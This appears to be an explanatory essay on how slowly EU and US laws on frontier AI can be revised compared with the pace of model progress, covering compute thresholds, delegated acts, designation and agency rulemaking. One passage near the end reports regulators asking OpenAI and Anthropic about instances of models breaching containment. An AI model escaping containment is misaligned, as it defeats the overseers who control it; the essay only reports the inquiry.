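# Legislative and regulatory revision cycles and the pace of frontier AI

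## How laws are revised and how fast frontier AI is changing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The European Union and three US states have enacted laws that place duties on the companies developing them. Each law specifies which models it covers and what their developers must do, and changing that text takes from a few months to several years. The models change faster by most existing measures. Lawyers, legislators and AI researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would let officials update the numbers in a law, while others would leave every change to the legislature. Others would write duties general enough to need no updating, pass temporary laws, or give governments standing emergency powers.

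Four laws recur throughout the debate:

- The EU AI Act, in the summary given by the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.
- California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety information, the largest of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all of them to report serious incidents.
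- New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to maintain safety plans and report safety incidents to the state.
- Illinois's SB 315 places transparency, safety-framework and incident-reporting duties on developers of the most powerful models.

The three state laws share a design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends this design, arguing that when detailed rules cannot keep up with a technology, lawmakers should start by requiring developers to disclose what they do.

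### The layers of law

"The law" on frontier AI consists of several kinds of text, and different people can change each.

| Layer | Who can change it | Steps | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | In the EU, the Commission proposes and Parliament and Council agree on a text; in a US state, both chambers pass a bill and the governor signs it | One legislative session at best, several years for a large new law |
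| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, where a statute grants the power | The Commission adopts a text, to which Parliament or Council may object | Several months to a year |
| Agency rule (US) | An agency, within its statute | The agency proposes a text, takes public comments and issues a final rule | One year to several |
| Guidance | The authority that applies the law | The authority publishes its reading of the law, often after consultation | Weeks to months |
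| Code of practice | The drafting group and the authority that approves it | Experts and companies work out a text, which each company may sign or decline | Under a year for the EU's first AI code |

Legal force decreases from the top of the table to the bottom. Courts enforce statutes and can strike down a delegated act or agency rule that goes further than its statute allows. They can also disagree with guidance. A code of practice matters to companies that sign it, and to others mainly as a sign of what the regulator expects.

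The AI Act shows roughly how long the top layer takes. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The proposal contained no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and Council added one during negotiations that began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and ended after it. That chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. Amending the Act took only about six months. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the two legislative bodies adopted it on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament. But the amendment mainly postponed duties, and the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators have not yet tried to tighten a contested definition that quickly, which would be harder.

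US states pass laws on a legislative calendar. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published the following June. Newsom signed another frontier AI bill, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after the veto.

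Moving a question from legislation to technical standards does not guarantee speed. Europe's standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about 41 months after the request, whereas the whole AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not issued a request by October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice that independent experts drafted with companies and others between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The European Parliament notes that the code is a practical aid to compliance, but that only a harmonised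 standard brings the legal presumption.

The relevant measure for frontier AI is the revision lag, the time between the evidence that a rule is out of date and the day a corrected rule becomes binding. Drafting and voting take up only part of that time. Someone must first notice the evidence and convince others of it, and most new rules have a grace period before they bind. The grace period alone lasted more than a year for the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

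### What a compute threshold does

The text most exposed to this lag is a number. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model of the standard design, engineers estimate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six arises because each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

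A compute threshold attaches a legal consequence to the amount of compute used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a "model with systemic risk", the class with the heaviest duties, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. Several US state laws include a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in their definition of a frontier model. Llama 3.1 is well above the EU threshold but well below the one in those state laws.

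Legislators want to regulate models capable of serious harm, and training compute has been a serviceable proxy because more of it has generally produced more capable models. A developer also knows the planned compute before training begins, and unlike a test score, it doesn't depend on who ran the test or how hard they tried. But a compute threshold can cover models that have become ordinary, and it can miss a dangerous model whose developer found a way to train it with less compute.

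Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. Their recommendation distinguishes changing a threshold's value from replacing its metric, two kinds of update that public debate tends to conflate. Changing the value only requires editing a number. Replacing compute with another metric, such as the number of users or a capability test, means deciding again what the law is about, and a legislature is less likely to delegate that decision to officials.

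### The pacing problem and its critics

People have long complained that law trails technology. The usual modern name for this, "the pacing problem", comes from *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011), a volume that the legal scholar Gary Marchant edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant attributed the gap to two causes. Many legal frameworks assume that society and technology are static, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those frameworks have been getting slower. On this account, faster technology explains only part of the gap, and a country could narrow it by fixing its own procedures.

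Regulating a technology early often fails, for reasons David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify or design the controls. By the time the harms are plain, firms and habits have grown up around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought dust from untarred roads would be the gravest problem cars caused. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. For a compute threshold, this means the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 matters less than who may change the figure and how quickly.

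The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objects to the idea that law is losing a race with technology. She argues that a lag between the two is not in itself a defect, since existing law already covers plenty of new technology. For example, a statute against fraud applies to fraud by telephone without amendment. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she sorts the real difficulties into four kinds: new conduct may need a new rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, an old rule may now cover too much or too little, or a rule may be obsolete.

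Her objection usefully shifts the burden of proof to the law's critics. They have to name a model that should be subject to a duty but no longer is, or a developer who is subject to one for no good reason. Showing that models have improved since the law passed is not enough. A fixed compute threshold can be tested this way because it can cover too much or too little. A duty to publish and follow a safety framework, however, may still work after several generations of models.

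Still, Bennett Moses's point is weaker where one missed case could be catastrophic, because the evidence she asks for might be the catastrophe itself. How much this objection matters depends on how fast the models are changing.

### How fast capabilities are growing

The most cited measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes humans, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore predicted to succeed half the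 time on tasks that take skilled professionals two hours. The agent usually finishes such tasks much sooner, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

METR's first data, from March 2025, showed frontier models' time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. With those tasks, the doubling time is about 196 days over the full series, although METR did not re-measure the models from before 2023. The doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. Later readings fall between these two figures, at about four months.

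These doubling times sound similar but lead to very different growth. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days. Anyone who cites "the METR trend" to a legislature needs to specify which doubling time they mean.

The measurements are also least reliable for long tasks, where regulators most need them. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models had already reached that range.

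A second measure is the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models designed to "reason" through a problem at length before answering appeared. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, with a caution about scores from before 2023. The index can rise in a straight line while time horizons keep doubling, because an index point does not correspond to a fixed number of hours.

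Neither measure shows how well models do ordinary work, which several publications from late 2026 address. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own office work, including the two that lead the Capabilities Index, and found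 that none met the standard for an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy problems because they need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. He points to data from inside OpenAI, where the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

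He is probably right about the level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which suggests a horizon of roughly three hours on real work, far below the 16 hours or more on METR's suite. But the horizon on real work also appears to be growing quickly. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and 35% of tasks twice as long by October. If the mix of tasks stayed comparable, the length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend, and it was measured on messy work not designed as a benchmark.

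Lawmakers can use the level to help judge how strict the duties should be today, and the rate to help judge how often those duties will need revisiting. Even in the sceptic's data, the rate is fast by a legislature's standards.

### Steady growth and sudden jumps

An average rate of progress doesn't show whether growth is steady or comes in jumps, and the difference matters to people drafting laws. If growth is steady, even if very fast, next year's frontier is roughly predictable. A legislature can schedule reviews or write in a number that rises by formula, and the harm from a late revision is proportional to the delay. A capability jump is a rise much larger than the recent trend predicts over the same period. Legislators can't schedule a revision for it in advance, so the new capability is in use for the whole time it takes to revise the law. If the jump comes from a better method rather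 than a bigger training run, a compute threshold may not detect it at all.

It is hard to tell the two apart at the time. In mid-January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks that looked too low. The best model at the time of the forecast, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about twelve. The long-run trend predicts growth by a factor of 1.3 over such an interval, and the faster trend predicts 1.8, but the observed factor was 2.4. This could have been a jump, but Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with both hardly any progress and a more than tenfold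 leap.

The pace of progress over 2026 as a whole is also uncertain. In November, METR published a heavily redacted study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The commentator Zvi reports the study's estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). The estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, with no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

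Epoch AI's table of public models allows a rough check. Anthropic's best scores rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 23 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This acceleration is close to the doubling in METR's study, but part of it came from Anthropic catching up with other companies. Across all companies, the top score rose by about 18 points a year from October 2025 to June 2026. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so this rate is hard to distinguish from the established 14 points a year.

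A government that relied on public models would therefore have seen fast and fairly steady growth, while people with access to internal models were reporting an acceleration. Public measurement also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, may publish much later, and skips some releases. After its update of 8 May 2026, its page still listed three models from April, including GPT-5.5, as having no time horizon.

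## The case for letting officials update thresholds: the EU AI Act

The purpose of a law on frontier AI can stay the same for a decade, but the threshold for which models it covers may be wrong within two years. For this reason, some people want officials to be able to update thresholds. They think elected legislators should require developers of the most dangerous models to test them and report incidents, and a regulator with technical staff should decide which models those are, as often as the evidence changes.

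The regulator has better information than a parliament for setting thresholds. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must record how much compute they used and show the record on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to it. Members of a parliament don't normally see this material. A regulator can also change one figure and leave the rest of the law alone, whereas a bill to change the figure gives every group with a grievance about the law a chance to seek an amendment. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because officials who changed a number can change it back. Collingridge recommended making decisions that can be reversed in this way.

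The usual objection is that unelected officials would decide who bears a legal duty. The EU addresses this by having Parliament and the Council define what the Commission may change and for how long. They can also block any single change or withdraw the power. The Commission has held such a power over the AI Act's 10^25 threshold since 1 August 2024. Nothing public up to December 2026 suggests that it has used it.

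### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. Software that screens job applicants could count as high-risk, while a spam filter would not. The scheme had no obvious category for a single model that thousands of companies could build into thousands of products.

Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that people noticed the draft Act's gap on general-purpose AI early. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, raised it in a public consultation in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI that November, and France developed the idea in 2022. By the end of that year, the member states had agreed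 that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. Parliament's position of June 2023 went further, with a tiered regime for what it called foundation models. Negotiators combined the two positions in talks that ended in December 2023.

Legislators agreed on the 10^25 figure in those last talks. In the Act's explanatory recitals, they called it an initial threshold that should change with the technology, but they didn't explain how they derived it. The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Legislators seem to have set it just below the training compute of the best models of 2023.

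Uuk uses this history to persuasively rebut the claim that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators, but the process was still slow. Four years passed between the first warnings and the day the new chapter began to apply, even though the law was a draft for most of that time and legislators could add a chapter without starting a new procedure. Correcting an enacted law would have required a new proposal.

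The episode only partly supports delegation, though. Delegation lets officials update an outdated threshold, but the problem ChatGPT exposed was a missing set of rules. If the Act had been in force in 2021 with today's update powers, the Commission could have changed a threshold but could not have created duties for a kind of model the Act did not cover.

### What the Commission can change, and how quickly

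Article 51(3) empowers and requires the Commission to update the threshold. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability alongside compute.

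The Commission has no clear power to drop compute as a metric. This seems deliberate, because the EU treaties let legislators delegate power over only the non-essential elements of a law. The Act therefore lets officials change the threshold's value but leaves most of the choice of metric to legislators, which is close to the distinction that Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

Article 97 and the EU's general rules on lawmaking set the procedure:

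1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts whom each member state has named. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.
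4. If neither objects, the new number enters into force. It can do so early if both tell the Commission that they have no objection.

An uncontested change would take at least four months on the ordinary timetable, or seven with an extension, plus the time for drafting. The Digital Omnibus, which went through the ordinary legislative process, took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the delegated route saves less time than one might expect. The better argument for it is political. Only one number is under discussion, and nobody has to assemble a majority in favour of it, because the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

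The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the term ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but existing delegated acts would stay in force.

The word "shall" binds the Commission only weakly, because the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary. EU judges have enforced a firmer duty of this kind. A 2012 law on biocides required the Commission to adopt delegated acts setting scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Even then, the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017, almost four years late. A government suing over the compute threshold would have a much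 weaker case, because Article 51(3) sets neither a deadline nor a trigger for an update.

The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, includes a trigger for updating a threshold. Its heaviest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission must adjust that figure when the EU's population has grown or shrunk by at least 5% since 2020, so that the threshold stays at about a tenth of the population. The AI Act's drafters could also have tied a duty to act to a measurable trigger, such as the number of models above the training compute threshold. The state of the art in AI is much harder to measure than population, but training compute can be counted.

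### Decisions about single models

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

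In the other direction, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
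- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users

These criteria also include a fixed number, since the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can amend the whole annex by delegated act, with the same objection period as for the compute threshold. A developer whose model has been designated can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, but must give new, objective and detailed reasons.

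The Commission's staff or the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, can start the designation process. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must include the developer's contact point, the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate or designate the model, but it is not required to do either.

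Designation could in principle be faster than any threshold change, because it requires no three-month wait and no vote. It also suits the case that most worries critics of compute thresholds, a dangerous model trained with little compute. But somebody has to notice such a model, and its developer has no compute-based duty to notify, because the model falls below the threshold.

The presumption differs from a designation because it applies without any decision about a particular model. A model can therefore carry the heaviest duties without having been designated, so statements that "the AI Office has designated model X" are often wrong. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Claims that it has designated particular models remain unproven unless the Commission confirms them.

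### Numbers in the guidelines

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. They contain two thresholds that are not in the Act. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. It also regards a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

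A third of the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company adapting that model would therefore have to use more compute than the Act's threshold for an entire model before it took on a provider's duties. If the original model had been trained with 10^27 FLOP, the company could use up to about 3.3 × 10^26 without taking on those duties.

The one-third rule is a relative threshold, so it needs no updating as models grow. However, a third may not be the right fraction, because developers now get some of their largest capability gains from training after the main run, and a modification well below a third could make a model considerably more dangerous. If a company cannot find out how much compute went into the original model, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Frontier developers seldom publish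 their training compute, so in practice companies will often use this fixed threshold, which is tied to the 10^25 figure from 2023.

The guidelines also cover what counts towards the total, such as compute used to generate synthetic training data. A broader method of counting puts more models over the threshold without changing the threshold itself. Article 53(5) gives the Commission power to set measurement methods by delegated act, which would be binding.

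Guidelines are the Commission's quickest instrument. It can revise them on its own initiative or when the member states or the AI Office ask, and neither Parliament nor Council has a formal veto. Few companies will want to challenge the Commission's interpretation in court. So officials have already been setting numerical thresholds for frontier AI, through the instrument with the least democratic control.

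### No review date for the threshold

Article 112 obliges the Commission to reassess various parts of the Act on a schedule. The compute threshold has no entry of its own.

| When | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 |
| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to extend the headings of Annex III, which systems need extra transparency, and how well supervision works |
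| By 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| About 1 November 2028 | The use of its delegated powers, in a report due nine months before their five-year term ends |
| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole |

The Commission therefore does not have to report on its power over the threshold until late 2028, nearly five years after negotiators chose the figure. It may change the threshold sooner, but while it must review the lists in Annex III and Article 5 every year, it has no similar duty to explain why it has left the threshold at 10^25.

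The yearly review may already have made a difference. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, legislators cited the duty to keep the prohibited practices under review, and they then banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban had strong public feeling behind it. A compute threshold is unlikely ever to attract such feeling, which is a reason to review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

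### The record up to December 2026

In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold but that it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

Legislators were amending the Act at the time. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The official text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates Parliament's position to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the regulation itself to 8 July. These dates conflict with the European Parliament's timeline, which gives 29 May as the adoption date, and they mean the procedure took nearly eight months rather than six. The regulation entered into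 force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the published law. That was six days before the main rules on high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

The EU postponed those rules by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and by a year for AI built into regulated products. According to the recitals, the delay was needed because standards were late and member states were slow to set up their supervisory and testing bodies, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. The problem was that the institutions needed to apply the rules were not ready, rather than that the rules had fallen behind the technology.

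The Omnibus left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it also did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, a September 2026 copy of the classification rules, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

A supporter of delegation would say this is how the system should work, since legislators had given the Commission the power to change the number and did not need to bargain over it themselves. But the arrangement also lets each institution wait for the other. Parliament and Council can point to the Commission's power, while the Commission can point out that they have just amended the Act and kept the figure. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. She objects that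 the Act overregulates high-risk systems, so her aims differ from those of people who worry about frontier models, but her description also fits how the Omnibus handled the threshold.

The scientific panel was also late. The Commission appointed its members only in June 2026, ten months after the chapter on general-purpose models began to apply, so there was no panel to send an alert before then. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October and its second regular meeting on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed the scope of their early work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account does not mention the compute threshold or any qualified alert. If the Commission had adopted a new threshold on 23 November,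 it would have taken effect in late February 2027 at the earliest, unless Parliament and Council had both waived their right to object.

The AI Office has been more active with its other powers. On 2 August 2026 it became able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, shortly before, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use this authority "with confidence and resolve". The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned the safety and security of models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In the autumn the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance of a model breaching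 containment, and included questions from the scientific panel.

The Commission is willing to act against particular companies but has left the general rule alone, probably partly for political reasons. Keeping the threshold requires no announcement. Raising it would have released some developers from duties just as the Commission was under pressure to enforce them, and lowering it would have added burdens in a year when the EU was promising to simplify its rules.

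### Too many models or too few

Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, thinks the 10^25 FLOP threshold needs re-examining. According to *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, a September 2026 report by the Taiwanese news outlet udn, he argues that hundreds of models will cross it in the next few years and that nobody knows how the AI Office would supervise them all. He also says that people believed the threshold pointed in the right direction when they set it three years ago, but the technology has changed since.

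Martens is worried about models that are in the systemic-risk class and perhaps should not be. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold does not help with these, because designation only adds models to the class. Short of a new threshold, the only relief is for developers to rebut the classification one model at a time, with the burden of proof on them. A developer of a once-advanced model could argue that it no longer matches the best, since Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But the Act reserves rebuttal for exceptional cases, and an argument that hundreds of developers can make is hardly exceptional.

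A stronger reply is that movable thresholds reduce legal certainty. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and those whose models fall in the systemic-risk class must pay for evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation and protection against model theft. If they release the model openly, they also lose an exemption from documentation duties. They can't budget for any of this if the threshold might change during a training run. Mario Mariniello, a colleague of Martens whom udn also interviewed, considers uncertainty, including about compliance standards, a much more serious problem for companies than regulation itself.

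That is a good argument against frequent or surprise changes, but a weaker one for never changing the threshold. The Commission could announce a new threshold a year in advance, or publish the conditions under which it would change it. Developers don't have certainty now, either, because they know that governments have asked for a different figure and that the Commission has not said whether it agrees.

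Officials have more time to decide than the criticism implies. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to Llama 3.1 and many other early models above 10^25, so an over-inclusive threshold has not yet placed its full burden on them. A new threshold adopted by early 2027 could still spare them that burden.

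Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder, because the two developments that Article 51(3) gives as examples can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of danger. More efficient hardware makes large training runs affordable to more companies, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models.

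The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep covering models as capable as those that 10^25 FLOP could produce in December 2023, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 27 by December 2026, to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than four times the level at which the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, so a large share of general-purpose models would face the heaviest duties. To single out the frontier, the Commission would instead have to raise the threshold well above 10^25 FLOP.

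The case for delegation depends on legislators settling the threshold's purpose and officials setting only the number, but under the Act an official who picks a new number also chooses between two aims. The definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising the threshold, while the broader goal of preventing large-scale harm gives some support to lowering it, at least for dangerous capabilities that now take less compute to develop. Legislators could have avoided this conflict by stating in Article 51(3) what the threshold should track. Because they did not, the Commission would be making a policy choice in what is presented as a technical update, which makes its reluctance easier to understand.

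Designation offers a way to serve both aims. The Commission could raise the general threshold so that it marks the frontier again, and designate smaller models that prove dangerous. That would require people who can find and test those models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement. At the current threshold, the AI Office must also supervise every model above 10^25 and judge each attempt at rebuttal.

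## The case for agency rulemaking: the American record

Congress could give a US agency more power over a frontier AI law than the European Commission has over the AI Act. The Commission can move the Act's compute threshold but probably can't drop compute as the metric. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has read the Constitution as letting Congress delegate power to an agency as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress could tell a department to identify the AI models most likely to cause mass casualties and let it choose both the metric and the threshold.

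*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to write a definition of frontier AI based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. Training has become more efficient, developers can now derive a capable small model from a large one, and newer reasoning models use much of their compute when they answer questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. Someone has to keep checking whether the definition still covers the right models, and Congress doesn't have the staff or time to do it.

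American supporters of delegation can also point to rulemaking procedure. An agency normally has to publish its reasoning, let anyone object, answer the serious objections and defend the result in court, whereas a legislature can change a number without explaining itself. The agency's process should produce better numbers, but it takes time.

### How an agency makes a rule

Suppose Congress had authorized the Commerce Department to set a compute threshold, and the department wanted to raise it from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. It would ordinarily use notice and comment, a process established by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the stages in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009).

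1. The department identifies the statute that authorises the rule. Without one, it has no power to act.
2. Staff collect data, draft the text and estimate costs. Officials told GAO that this early work is sometimes a major part of the whole process.
3. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft, generally within 90 days. It reviewed 12 of the rules in GAO's sample, and 10 of them changed.
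4. The department publishes the proposal and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
5. It answers the comments, revises the text, sends it through White House review again and publishes the final rule. The rule normally binds at least 30 days later, or 60 if it is a "major" rule, which generally means one with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more.
6. Congress can cancel the rule by a joint resolution, which the president must sign unless both chambers override a veto. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" without a new statute.
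7. Anyone the rule harms can sue. A court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers or failed to give adequate reasons.

Blocking a rule is harder for Congress than for the EU's legislators. Either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act alone, but Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1983. The REINS Act, a bill from 2011, would have reversed the default by requiring Congress to approve each major rule before it took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *REINS Act*.

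If Congress disapproved a change in the threshold to 10^27, the agency also could not be sure whether a later change to 5 × 10^26 would count as "substantially the same". Courts have barely examined that phrase, so a cautious agency might leave the threshold unchanged for years.

Agencies can skip the proposal stage when they have "good cause" to find public comment impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, or when a rule involves military or foreign affairs, including export controls. An agency that relies on one of these exceptions often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. GAO estimated from a random sample of 1,338 final rules that agencies skipped the proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010.

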